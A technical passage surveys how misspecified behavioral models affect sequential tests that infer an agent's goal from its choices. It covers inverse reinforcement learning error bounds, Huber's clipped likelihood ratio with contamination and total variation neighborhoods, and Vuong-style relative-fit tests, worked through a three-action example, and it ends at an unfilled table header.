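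The bound can be too loose to be useful, as the three-action example shows. Let the reward be (1 − θ) times the reward of G0 plus θ times that of G1, with θ between 0 and 1 and β = 1. This family meets both assumptions, with k = 0.0234. For the agent with 3 percent slips, the KL divergence from P0 is 0.077, so the bound on the squared error is 6.6. But the squared error can't exceed 1 in this family, so the bound rules out nothing. The estimate from unlimited data is θ̃ = 0.73, which is closer to the wrong goal, G1, than to the true goal, G0. k is small because the nominal policies near G0 hardly change with θ, so a small change in behavior moves the estimate a long way.

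Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the theory, because the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence in every case. In their grid worlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal, and an agent could settle for a smaller reward nearby. Some simulated agents underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

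For the human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model blended a near-optimal policy with the imitation, and the inferred position became more accurate as the imitation's share rose. This supports the idea that better models give better inferences, but the blend moved straight toward the correct model, and someone modeling a real agent doesn't know which direction to move in. All of these experiments also had only one unknown number to infer.

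### A small bias that ruins the estimate

Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error greater than half the largest possible value.

In their illustration, actions lie between 0 and 1, and a θ near 1 favors high actions while a θ near 0 favors low ones. The agent has a θ near 0 but enormously overvalues a tiny interval around the action 1. An observer who sees the agent take that action infers a θ near 1. The interval can be so narrow that it adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, even though the only observed action falls inside it.

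Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias must fall exactly on the actions that appear in the data. The construction also violates log-concavity. Their defense is reasonable when an agent's habits are unrelated to the observer's sample, but it would not cover an agent that chooses its actions to mislead the observer.

### What "robust to misspecification" means

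Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness to misspecification as a yes-or-no property rather than measure the size of the error. Suppose an agent turns its reward into a policy by a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the observer learns the agent's exact policy and looks for a reward from which f would produce it. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if the reward found this way is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that the observer finds an equivalent reward when f is the correct model, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

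Two rewards are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order. Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any agent that gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong β.

The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β because its formula contains β only in the product β·Q. An observer who assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.5 infers rewards that are half their true size, and halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

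A goal test doesn't have this tolerance, because it holds the rewards fixed and so can't rescale them to compensate for a wrong β. That is why the drift was positive for an agent with the exact rewards of G0 and a β of 0.5, even though Skalse and Abate's learner would have recovered that agent's goal perfectly.

The optimality model, under which an agent takes only optimal actions, is not robust to any misspecification. Skalse and Abate treat this model as a rule that assigns to each reward the set of optimal actions in every situation. If the agent's actual rule gives a different set for some reward, the observer infers another reward for which that set is optimal, and so one with different optimal policies from the true reward. A goal test fails even more abruptly, because an optimal policy gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so one slip permanently reduces the likelihood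 of the true goal to zero.

### Why very mild errors can be enough

The 2023 analysis also showed that the standard models don't tolerate a wrong discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. It left open whether a slightly wrong factor does only slight damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses that question using a distance between rewards that runs from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart.

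For any two different discount factors, however close, they prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. In their example, an agent can travel from a start to an end either directly or through a middle state. They raise the reward for the step into the middle state by 0.99·x and lower the reward for the step out of it by x. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel, so its behavior stays the same. For an agent with a factor of 0.98, the changes make the detour more valuable by 0.01·x, which is 10 when x is 1,000, and x can be arbitrarily large. An observer whose discount factor is off by 0.01 may therefore infer a reward that favors the wrong route.

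A wrong belief about where actions lead has the same effect. Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioral model, including the Boltzmann model, is safe against arbitrarily small changes in the policy. A reward that very slightly favors an action and one that very slightly disfavors it produce almost the same behavior, so a tiny change in behavior can make an observer confuse them. Requiring all rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because most of that size may come from terms that don't affect any choice.

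Skalse and Abate also criticize the earlier bound. They call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and point out that, in most applications, many rewards fit the data equally well and the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward moves the parameters far without changing any ranking, and a very small reward is close to its negative even though the two rank everything in opposite orders.

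The two sets of results are compatible. In the detour example, the likelihood is flat as x varies, so k is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem does not apply. A small model error does little harm when choices determine the reward sharply, but it can do a great deal when they barely distinguish one reward from another. Hong and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, as could arise in their grid worlds, the bound is 500, compared with 0.077 for the agent with 3 percent slips.

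Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, as they acknowledge, and a single vulnerable pair of rewards is enough to invalidate a guarantee. An observer testing between two particular goals needs to know only whether that pair is vulnerable. The theorems show that the observer cannot assume the pair is safe just because the model is nearly right.

### Myopic agents and overlooked options

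Experiments from 2020 and 2021 give some idea of what happens outside the worst case. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with known biases, such as optimism, short planning horizons and an exaggerated sense of control, and computed exact Bayesian posteriors over the reward. They scored the posteriors by log loss, which is high when the true reward gets a low probability. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 sometimes did worse than one who kept the prior. In those cases, watching the agent had, on average, lowered the probability the observer gave the true reward.

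One example is a myopic agent in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The agent plans at most four steps ahead, so from its starting point it can detect only the bottom reward, and it goes there. A Boltzmann agent would make that trip only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann behavior concludes that this is the case. But the agent would have preferred the top reward if it had looked further ahead. Seeing the same trip again would make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

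Chan and colleagues also found support for improving the model. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Even an observer who confused two forms of myopia, a fixed planning horizon and heavy discounting, did better than the Boltzmann observer. However, the observed agents were simulated, and each had a single bias from a list the researchers had written.

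An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. An observer who assumes that the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the observer updates strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. This happens when the agent's choice is the best of the options it considered but the worst of those the observer thinks it considered. Suppose a person chooses between options worth 0 and 1 and takes the better one. If the observer believes the alternatives were worth 2 and 3, the person appears to prefer the worst option.

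In randomized tests on four grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues found a median loss of zero for every type of choice-set error. The largest losses arose when the best choice wasn't available to the person, and the person's actual choice set and the one the observer assumed each contained options missing from the other. They also tested a realistic bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal. The best route avoided lava and ended somewhere other than the goal, so this person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the observer inferred the reward very poorly.

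A similar mistake makes the three-action test fail. Suppose an agent has the rewards of G0 and β = 1, as the observer assumes, but is unaware of action a. It takes b with probability 100/101 and c with probability 1/101. The first c raises L(n) from 1 to 100, so the test rejects the true goal with probability one, on average at choice 101. Here too the raw counts would show that the model is wrong, because the agent never takes a.

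*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews two ways to improve the behavioral model. Some researchers have added findings from psychology by hand, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Others have tried to learn the model from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning the reward and the behavioral model together from one body of data, with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. The observer in a goal test therefore cannot get the model from the choices under test and needs other evidence, such as the behavior of similar agents whose goals are known.

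### From a reward estimate to an error rate

These results concern the reward that an observer infers, and a sequential test can reject the true goal more often than its guarantee allows even when that inference is accurate. Suppose the agent in the three-action example slips onto c in only 0.3 percent of its choices. Hong and colleagues' bound is now tight enough to place the estimate from unlimited data within 0.47 of θ = 0, and therefore closer to G0 than to G1. The actual estimate is 0.29. But the one-sided test with α = 0.01 rejects G0 in about 2 percent of runs, twice the guaranteed limit. The estimate averages over all the choices, but a few unlucky ones can push L(n) over the threshold and stop the test.

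To get an error guarantee, the observer has to know something about the actual policy before the test begins, such as a family of policies that contains it. If the agent has the rewards of G0 and an unknown β, the observer can divide the probability of all the choices under P1 by the largest probability that any β gives them under G0. This ratio cannot exceed the one computed with the true β, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of falsely rejecting G0 to α. The method protects the agent with β = 0.5 and restores the tolerance that Skalse and Abate found in the Boltzmann model.

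Fitting β does not protect an agent whose departures are of another kind, such as slips, for which the richer model has no parameter. For the agent with 3 percent slips, the best-fitting β is 0.71, which lowers the KL divergence from G0's nominal policy from 0.077 to 0.045. That is still more than the 0.036 divergence from P1, so the test still rejects the true goal in the long run. Fitting β raises the slip rate at which this begins only from 2.13 percent to about 2.7 percent.

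The other possibility is that the observer knows a limit on how often the agent departs from the model. If the agent slips onto c in at most 0.3 percent of its choices, the mean likelihood ratio per choice is at most 0.997 + 0.003 × 100 = 1.297. Dividing every factor by 1.297 brings the mean back to one or less, which restores the guarantee. The growth rate under P1 falls from 0.367 to 0.107, so a rejection takes about 43 choices instead of 12.5. None of the theorems above provides such a limit, since Hong and colleagues' bound takes the model's error as given. The limit also has to be tight. If the observer knows only that slips stay below 1 percent, the divisor is 1.99, and the corrected evidence tends to shrink even when the agent follows P1 exactly.

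## The case for widening each goal hypothesis: Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

Dividing every factor by 1.99 guards against slips onto c, but it also weakens the evidence from a and b, which did no harm. Limiting only the factors large enough to do damage weakens less of the evidence. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) proposed this for tests between any two distributions. He required that a few bad observations never outweigh all the others. The likelihood ratio fails this requirement because a single factor close to zero or infinity can decide the whole product. Huber therefore clips the factors: he fixes two constants, one below 1 and one above, and replaces any factor outside that range with the nearer constant.

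Huber derived the two constants from an explicit assumption about how far the true distribution may lie from the nominal one, and proved that the resulting test has the smallest possible worst-case errors under that assumption. In a goal test, G0 then stands for every policy in a neighborhood of P0, and G1 for every policy in a neighborhood of P1. The observer chooses the radius ε of the neighborhoods, and justifying that choice is a separate problem.

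### Two neighborhoods of a policy

Huber worked with two kinds of neighborhood. The contamination neighborhood of P0 contains every policy of the form

R = (1 − ε)·P0 + ε·H,

where H is any set of action probabilities whatever. The agent follows P0 in a share 1 − ε of its choices and does something else in the rest, and the observer doesn't have to say what. With ε = 0.03, this neighborhood contains the agent that slips onto c in 3 percent of its choices. It also contains agents that slip onto b, or onto b and c in any mixture.

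The total variation neighborhood contains every policy that gives each event a probability within ε of the one P0 gives it, and it is larger than the contamination neighborhood. An agent in it acts as if it picks an action from P0 and then switches to another in at most a fraction ε of its choices. The switch may depend on the action it first picked, whereas under contamination slips occur regardless of that action.

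The choice of neighborhood matters most for the rival goal. An agent that follows P1 takes c in 10 percent of its choices. If it slips at random in 3 percent of its choices, that share can fall only to 9.7 percent. If it slips just as often but only when it would have taken c, the share can fall to 7 percent. The contamination neighborhood is therefore enough for an observer who expects inattention, but a selective aversion to c requires the total variation neighborhood.

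### The pair that is hardest to tell apart

A G0 agent looks most like a G1 agent if it slips onto the actions with the highest ratio P1/P0. Each slip there raises the denominator and lowers the ratio. Once the highest ratio has fallen to the second highest, further slips must be split between both actions to lower the maximum. When the slips run out, the ratio has a ceiling, K. Likewise, a G1 agent looks most like a G0 agent if it slips onto the actions with the lowest ratios, which raises those ratios to a floor, k. The resulting policies, Q0 and Q1, are the least-favorable pair. Their likelihood ratio, Q1/Q0, is the clipped likelihood ratio between P0 and P1. It equals P1/P0 where that lies between k and K, and the nearer of the two bounds elsewhere.

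The size of the neighborhoods determines the constants. Write U for the set of actions whose ratio P1/P0 is above K, and W for those whose ratio is below k. For contamination,

K = (1 − ε)·P1(U) / [(1 − ε)·P0(U) + ε],

k = [(1 − ε)·P1(W) + ε] / [(1 − ε)·P0(W)].

For total variation,

K = [P1(U) − ε] / [P0(U) + ε],

k = [P1(W) + ε] / [P0(W) − ε].

The formulas differ because a total variation departure can take probability away from a chosen set of actions, while contamination shrinks all of them by the same factor, 1 − ε. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give both in an equivalent form. The sets U and W themselves depend on K and k, so in general one has to search for the values that fit. In the three-action example, U contains only c and W only a, and ε = 0.03 gives these policies and factors:

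| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination: Q0 | 0.872 | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Contamination: Q1 | 0.806 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Contamination: factor Q1/Q0 | 0.924 | 1 | 3.13 |
| Total variation: Q0 | 0.869 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| Total variation: Q1 | 0.830 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Total variation: factor Q1/Q0 | 0.955 | 1 | 2.26 |

The first row is the earlier agent with 3 percent slips, whose true goal the unclipped test always eventually rejects. This agent is the worst case that the contamination neighborhood allows. With the new factors, its drift falls from +0.041 to −0.033. A choice of c now multiplies the evidence against G0 by 3.13 instead of 100, so a rejection takes at least five such choices. A choice of a is also weaker evidence than before, because an agent with goal G1 might have chosen it by a slip.

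### Why no other pair gives larger errors

The claim that Q0 is the worst case needs a proof because the neighborhood contains infinitely many policies and the test may run for any number of choices. Huber's proof uses stochastic ordering, which compares distributions by how likely they are to produce large values.

When an agent in the contamination neighborhood of P0 makes a single choice, the factor is above 1 only if the agent takes c, which has probability at most 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 = 0.031 under any policy in the neighborhood. The factor is at least 1 if the agent takes b or c, which has probability at most 0.97 × 0.101 + 0.03 = 0.128. Q0 reaches both limits at once, so no policy in the neighborhood is more likely than Q0 to produce a factor above any given level.

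To go from one choice to many, we can give two agents, one with policy R and one with policy Q0, the same random number between 0 and 1 at each choice. Each agent takes c if the number is low, b if it is in a middle range and a if it is high, with ranges that match its own probabilities. Because of the ordering, the factor from the Q0 agent is never smaller than the factor from the R agent. The product for Q0 is therefore at least as large after every choice, so if the test rejects G0 for the R agent, it rejects G0 for the Q0 agent at the same choice or earlier. The same argument covers the SPRT, because the larger product can't reach the lower threshold before the smaller one does. For agents near P1, the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that Q1 is the policy most likely to be mistaken for G0. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026)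 states the general result that if the ordering holds for a single observation, the same pair is least favorable for every sample size.

The argument still holds if R changes from one choice to the next. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, note that dependence between observations can't raise the errors either, as long as each conditional distribution stays inside its neighborhood. The guarantee therefore holds even if an agent slips more after a mistake or as it grows tired, provided that its chance of slipping, given everything that has happened so far, stays below ε at every choice. An average slip rate of 3 percent isn't enough if the agent is careful for long stretches but slips on half its choices in short bouts.

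Huber's version of the sequential test had two thresholds, and Saha and Ramdas point out that he did not explain how to set them for a prescribed error level. If the upper threshold is 1/α, Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false rejection to α, because the clipped factor has an expectation of one under Q0 and at most one under every other policy in the neighborhood. For the agent with 3 percent slips and α = 0.01, that chance is at most 1 percent and at least 0.32 percent. The lower bound holds because the product can't be above 313 when the test stops.

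The guarantee also holds for some agents outside the neighborhood, because it requires only a mean factor of at most one. In the example, every agent whose probability of c is at most about 1/28 of its probability of a meets this condition. For the unclipped ratio, the limit is 1/899, which is the proportion under P0 itself. The agent with the rewards of G0 and a β of 0.5 meets the condition for the clipped ratio, with a mean factor of 0.997. Its policy is far from P0, at a total variation distance of 0.167, but most of the difference is in the probability of b, which has a factor of 1.

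Clipping gives no such protection to the agent that is unaware of action a, because its factors are still never below 1. The clipped test rejects its true goal the fifth time the agent chooses c, which happens after 505 choices on average instead of 101.

### What the protection costs

Clipping slows the test when G1 is true and the agent never slips. Under contamination with ε = 0.03, the clipped evidence grows by 0.051 per choice instead of 0.367, so it reaches 100 after about 90 choices instead of 12.5. If the G1 agent slips onto a in 3 percent of its choices, the worst behavior its neighborhood allows, the test takes about 97 choices.

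| Radius ε | Contamination, no slips | Contamination, worst case | Total variation, no slips | Total variation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 1% | 34 | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| 3% | 90 | 97 | 103 | 244 |
| 4% | 142 | 161 | 228 | 1,135 |

These figures are ln 100 divided by the growth rate, which leaves out overshoot. Clipping keeps the overshoot small, so including it would add at most 22 choices to the first figure in the 3 percent row.

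Clipping does well compared with the corrections in the last section. With a limit of 0.3 percent on the slips, it needs about 20 choices for a rejection, while dividing every factor by a constant needs 43. At 1 percent, division no longer works, and clipping needs 34. Including 3 percent slips onto c in both nominal policies gave a rejection after about 52 choices. The clipped test needs about 55 for the same G1 agent, but it doesn't assume where the slips fall.

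No test that offers the same protection can guarantee a growth rate throughout the neighborhood of P1 that is higher than the KL divergence of Q1 from Q0, which is the clipped likelihood ratio's growth rate under Q1. Fauß and colleagues explain that a least-favorable pair, such as Q0 and Q1, is also the most similar pair the two neighborhoods contain, by a family of measures that includes KL divergence.

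When the agent follows P1 exactly, another test with the same guarantee could do only slightly better than Huber's. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a lower limit on the expected number of choices for any test that keeps its error below α throughout a total variation neighborhood of P0. The limit is ln(1/α) divided by the smallest KL divergence of the agent's policy from any policy in that neighborhood. For P1 and a radius of 0.03, the limit is about 90 choices. Huber's total variation test needs 103, so another test could save at most about 13. The rest of the increase from 12.5 is due to the guarantee itself.

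An observer can reach that limit by widening only G0. Gül extends Huber's total variation result to unequal radii, and a radius of 0.03 for G0 and zero for G1 gives the factors 0.921, 1 and 3.23. The test then needs 90 choices to identify a G1 agent that never slips. But if the G1 agent refuses c as often as a 3 percent radius would allow, the test needs about 346 choices. Widening G1 as well would reduce this to 244, but would not help protect G0 when G0 is the true goal.

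The main criticism of this approach is that it prepares for a worst case that may never occur. Fauß and colleagues accept this criticism when the observer can estimate the unknown quantity reliably, and in that case they recommend a method that adapts to the data. Saha and Ramdas (2026) use such a method. Their test estimates the agent's policy from its past choices, clips the ratio of this estimate to P0, and needs no rival policy. As α goes to zero, the test's expected length matches the lower limit for every policy that lies outside the neighborhood and gives each action a positive probability.

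This adaptive test has two drawbacks for testing goals. Learning the policy takes time, and in the example the bound on the log evidence lost to learning is loose enough that the expected log evidence may need about 300 choices to reach ln 100. More seriously, the test eventually rejects G0 for any such policy outside the neighborhood, whether or not it resembles P1, including the policy of the agent with a β of 0.5. The error guarantee of Huber's test holds for that agent because only departures toward G1 count against G0.

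### When the neighborhoods overlap

As the radius grows, Q0 and Q1 move closer together until they meet. In total variation, they meet at a radius of 0.0495, where both equal the policy that takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.8495, 0.1 and 0.0505. An agent with this policy may be pursuing G0 and slipping toward c, or pursuing G1 and avoiding c. Both descriptions fit the same action probabilities, so no test can separate the two goals, however many choices the agent makes.

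If D is the total variation distance between P0 and P1, the total variation neighborhoods meet at a radius of D/2. The contamination neighborhoods meet at a larger radius, ε = D/(1 + D). A policy in both contamination neighborhoods must give each action at least 1 − ε times the larger of its two nominal probabilities. These larger probabilities sum to 1 + D, so such a policy exists only if (1 − ε)(1 + D) is at most 1. In the example, D is 0.099 and the limit is about 0.090. At that limit, a G0 agent that slips onto c in about 9 percent of its choices behaves exactly like a G1 agent that slips onto a just as often.

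The worst-case waiting time in the table rises steeply as the radius approaches the limit. In total variation, it is 244 choices at a radius of 3 percent, 1,135 at 4 percent, and more than 5,000 at 4.5 percent. Fauß and colleagues use the term over-robustification for the general problem, in which neighborhoods that are too large make the worst case so pessimistic that the test stops working well under ordinary conditions.

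In the example, the neighborhoods are disjoint only at small radii because both goals rank action a first, and the policies differ by less than ten percentage points on any event. If the agent instead chose between two actions, and each goal's policy gave probability 0.9 to a different one, D would be 0.8. The neighborhoods would then be disjoint up to a radius of 0.4 in total variation and 0.444 under contamination.

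When the agent's situation varies, the observer can compute k and K separately for each situation. Where the two neighborhoods overlap, the factor is 1, so the agent's choice provides no evidence. All the evidence comes from situations where the goals call for sufficiently different behavior. ε has to limit the slips in each of those situations separately.

### Which neighborhoods have a worst case

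In the ordering argument, Q0 had to maximize two probabilities at once, that of c and that of b or c. Not every neighborhood contains a policy that does this. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition under which one exists. Let v(A) be the largest probability that any policy in the neighborhood gives to a set of actions A. If the neighborhood contains every policy that respects these upper limits, and the limits satisfy

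v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all sets A and B, then v is a 2-alternating capacity. For two disjoint hypotheses of this kind, a least-favorable pair exists and the best worst-case test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between its members. The inequality guarantees that when one set of actions lies inside another, a single policy can reach the upper limit for both. Contamination and total variation neighborhoods meet the condition, with v(A) equal to (1 − ε)·P0(A) + ε for the first and P0(A) + ε for the second, up to a maximum of 1.

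Huber and Strassen describe their condition as also necessary "in a certain sense". Bednarski (1982) gave another version of the converse, in which the existence of least informative pairs implies that a set of distributions comes from a 2-alternating capacity.

A KL neighborhood fails the condition, even though KL divergence determines the drift and so seems a natural measure of the distance between policies. The policy in the neighborhood that takes c most often raises the probability of c and lowers those of a and b in proportion, so a stays 8.99 times as likely as b. The policy that takes b or c most often raises the probabilities of those two in proportion, so b stays a hundred times as likely as c. These policies differ, so the worst case depends on the level. Gül reports that KL neighborhoods have no least-favorable pair in Huber's sense, and that the guarantees available for them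 hold only in the limit of many observations.

*Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) adds that the ordering condition is stronger than necessary for a single observation and one given threshold, because it requires a pair that is worst for all thresholds. In a sequential test, the factor needed for a rejection changes with the evidence already collected, so an observer who wants an exact worst case still needs a pair that is worst at every threshold.

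### How long the widened test runs

Huber's theorem bounds the test's errors but not its length. For the one-sided test, the ordering gives the worst case for both. A G1 agent with policy Q1 produces the smallest product at every point, so no other agent in the neighborhood takes longer to detect. For the SPRT, the ordering isn't enough to bound the length, because a G0 agent with larger factors may take longer to reach the lower threshold, which lengthens the test, or may reach the upper one sooner, which shortens it.

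Pham (1985), in *Robust Sequential Testing*, found conditions under which Huber's pair is also the worst for the expected number of observations. He let the two nominal distributions approach each other while their neighborhoods shrank at a matching rate. In that limit, the SPRT between Q0 and Q1 is minimax, meaning it has the best worst-case performance, provided the largest error probabilities don't exceed one half. The result suits hypotheses that differ slightly in every observation, so it fits the three-action example poorly, where the nominal policies are fixed and differ by a factor of 100 on a single action.

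*Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) designs tests directly against the distributions that make the expected run longest. In one simulated case with error rates close to 1 percent, a fixed-length test needed 75 observations, and the sequential test still needed considerably fewer on average. Fauß and colleagues write that nobody had rigorously shown that strictly minimax sequential tests exist before this line of work, and that such tests are harder to design than Huber's.

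### Small changes in the radius

Vallinayagam and colleagues study how the radius affects the sample complexity, which is the smallest number of observations at which some test has worst-case error probabilities that sum to at most one tenth. They prove that a sufficiently small radius changes the sample complexity by no more than a constant factor. In the example, their condition covers radii up to about 0.9 percent. This factor isn't always negligible. In the table, the time to rejection at a radius of 1 percent is already almost three times what it was without clipping.

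Beyond this range, the sample complexity can increase sharply. One example uses two distributions over three symbols. The third symbol has probability 2ε under one distribution and never occurs under the other, so a single appearance is decisive. The probabilities of the first two symbols differ by 10ε and 8ε, which makes them much less informative. With total variation neighborhoods of radius ε, the third symbol can have probability ε under both hypotheses, so it no longer helps distinguish them. The test must then rely on the other two symbols, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. At half that radius, the third symbol is still informative, and the test needs on the order of 1/ε observations. For ε = 0.001, halving the radius therefore reduces the number of observations from millions to thousands. Even reducing the radius by a vanishing fraction of ε can change the order of magnitude,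 though changes on the scale of ε² cannot. The same is true of contamination neighborhoods.

Vallinayagam and colleagues also find that, up to constant factors, a test needs at least as many observations for a total variation radius of ε as for a contamination radius of ε, and at most as many as for a contamination radius of 2ε. The worst-case times in the example follow this order: 97 choices for contamination at 3 percent, 244 for total variation at 3 percent, and about 550 for contamination at 6 percent. They find that a test needs about the same number of observations against an adversary who sees all the data before deciding which observations to corrupt, after an arbitrarily small proportional change in ε.

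Underestimating the radius can make a test useless as well as slow. For another choice of ε in the same kind of construction, they show that if a test is designed for a radius very slightly too small, the sum of its two worst-case error probabilities can approach one as observations accumulate, which is no better than ignoring the data and tossing a coin.

The three-action test degrades more gradually. Suppose the observer clips for 3 percent contamination, but the G0 agent slips onto c in 4 percent of its choices. The drift is still negative, at −0.021, and by the identity behind the bound α^h, the chance of a false rejection is between 3.5 and 7 percent instead of the guaranteed 1 percent. The drift changes sign at a slip rate of about 5.7 percent, compared with 2.13 percent for the unclipped test. At 6 percent, the clipped test rejects the true goal with probability one, after roughly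 1,500 choices.

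## The case for asking only which goal model fits better

Huber's guarantee fails if the observer underestimates the radius, and overestimating it makes the test slow or useless. An observer can avoid choosing a radius by accepting that neither nominal policy describes the agent exactly and testing the weaker claim that one is closer than the other to the actual policy R. The question of which is closer has an answer for every R, so a test can keep its stated error rate even when the behavioral model is wrong. But inferring the agent's goal from the better fit requires a further argument.

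### Vuong's test for two wrong models

Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Model Selection and Non-nested Hypotheses*, tested the null hypothesis that two models are equally close to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. His method works whether both models, one or neither is misspecified. For two nominal policies, the difference between the divergences is the drift, so the null hypothesis is that the drift is zero. The observer can estimate the drift without knowing R, because it is the mean log-likelihood ratio of a single choice.

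Let d̄ be the average of these log ratios over n choices and σ̂ their standard deviation. Vuong's statistic is

V = √n·d̄/σ̂.

If the drift is zero and n is large, V approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Large positive values favor P1, and large negative values favor P0. To test the claim that P0 is at least as close as P1 at a one percent error rate, the observer rejects it when V exceeds 2.33.

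Since n·d̄ equals ln L(n), V uses the same evidence as the SPRT. But Vuong's test compares ln L(n) with its estimated standard deviation, √n·σ̂, while the SPRT compares it with a fixed threshold. For the agent with 3 percent slips, ln L(n) averages 41 after 1,000 choices, with a standard deviation of about 26, so V is typically about 1.6, which isn't significant even at the five percent level. V typically reaches 2.33 only after about 2,200 choices, and the observer then correctly concludes that P1 is closer to R in KL divergence.

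The test gets more complicated if the observer fits β separately for each goal. The two models then overlap, because at β = 0 every goal gives the same random policy. Vuong first tests whether the data can distinguish the models, then compares their fit. According to *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014), the overall error rate is at most the larger of the two steps' error rates. *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models* (Golden, 2000) extended the method to other measures of fit.

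Like the likelihood ratio, Vuong's test cannot show that all the candidate models are wrong (*J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models*, 2026). A V near zero may mean both policies fit well or both fit badly.

The normal approximation also needs enough observations of the rare action. At a slip rate of 2.13 percent, the two policies are equally close to R, but a sample of 80 choices has a 16 percent chance of containing no c. The log ratios in such a sample are all zero or slightly negative and vary very little, so V is about −27, which looks like overwhelming evidence that P0 is closer. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), subtitled "the number of exceedances is the sample size," addresses a similar problem with forecasts of extreme events.

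### Universal inference and its fixed threshold

Universal inference, which Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs almost no assumptions except a correct model. The observer splits the data in half and uses one half to pick the best of the candidate models. The observer then keeps every candidate whose likelihood on the other half is at least α times that of the one picked. If a candidate is true, the observer keeps it with probability at least 1 − α.

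Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, show that when every candidate is wrong, the observer can discard the closest one even in a mild case. A coin lands heads with a probability barely above one half, and the candidates give heads a probability of 1/4 or 3/4, so the second is slightly closer. In about half of all samples, the observer picks the first candidate using the first half of the data, and in about half of those, that candidate also fits the rest of the data better. As in Yang and Zhu's coin example, a small surplus of heads or tails is enough to decide the result, so in a large sample the observer discards the closest candidate about a quarter of the time.

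The threshold causes this because it stays at ln(1/α) however large n is, while the fluctuations in the sum of n log ratios grow in proportion to √n.

Park and colleagues replace the likelihood ratio test with a test of relative fit. For a distance or divergence ρ, its null hypothesis is

ρ(R, P0) ≤ ρ(R, P1).

With KL divergence, they reject it when the average log ratio exceeds a normal quantile times σ̂/√n, which is the one-sided form of Vuong's test. An observer with two fixed goals doesn't need to split the data because there is nothing to estimate.

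Their theorem bounds the error rate by α plus an extra term that shrinks as n grows. The rate of shrinkage is between n^0 and n^(−1/2), depending on how heavy the tails of the log ratios are. To keep σ̂ from vanishing, they add random noise to each log ratio, but the extra term grows as the noise shrinks. At their suggested noise level of 0.01, the extra term can contain a factor of a million, so the guarantee is of little use except in enormous samples.

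When the log ratios are bounded, Park and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to give a guarantee that is exact at every fixed sample size. In the three-action example, the log ratios have a range of 4.72. If the agent follows P1, the average log ratio exceeds the Hoeffding threshold after about 380 choices, compared with 80 for the normal approximation.

Takatsu (2025), in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, confirms that universal inference is not guaranteed to keep the best approximation when the model is wrong. He also shows that it can be too conservative in well-behaved models, where the chance of discarding the best approximation may shrink to zero. His correction raises this chance to α, but only in the limit of large samples.

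### Closer by which distance

Which policy is closer depends on the measure. The squared Hellinger distance between R and a policy P is

H²(R, P) = 1 − Σ √(R(x)·P(x)),

and the squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences in probability. The table applies four measures to two agents that both pursue G0. One follows P0 with 3 percent slips onto c, and the other has a β of 0.5 where the observer assumes 1.

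| Measure | Slips: to P0 | Slips: to P1 | β = 0.5: to P0 | β = 0.5: to P1 |
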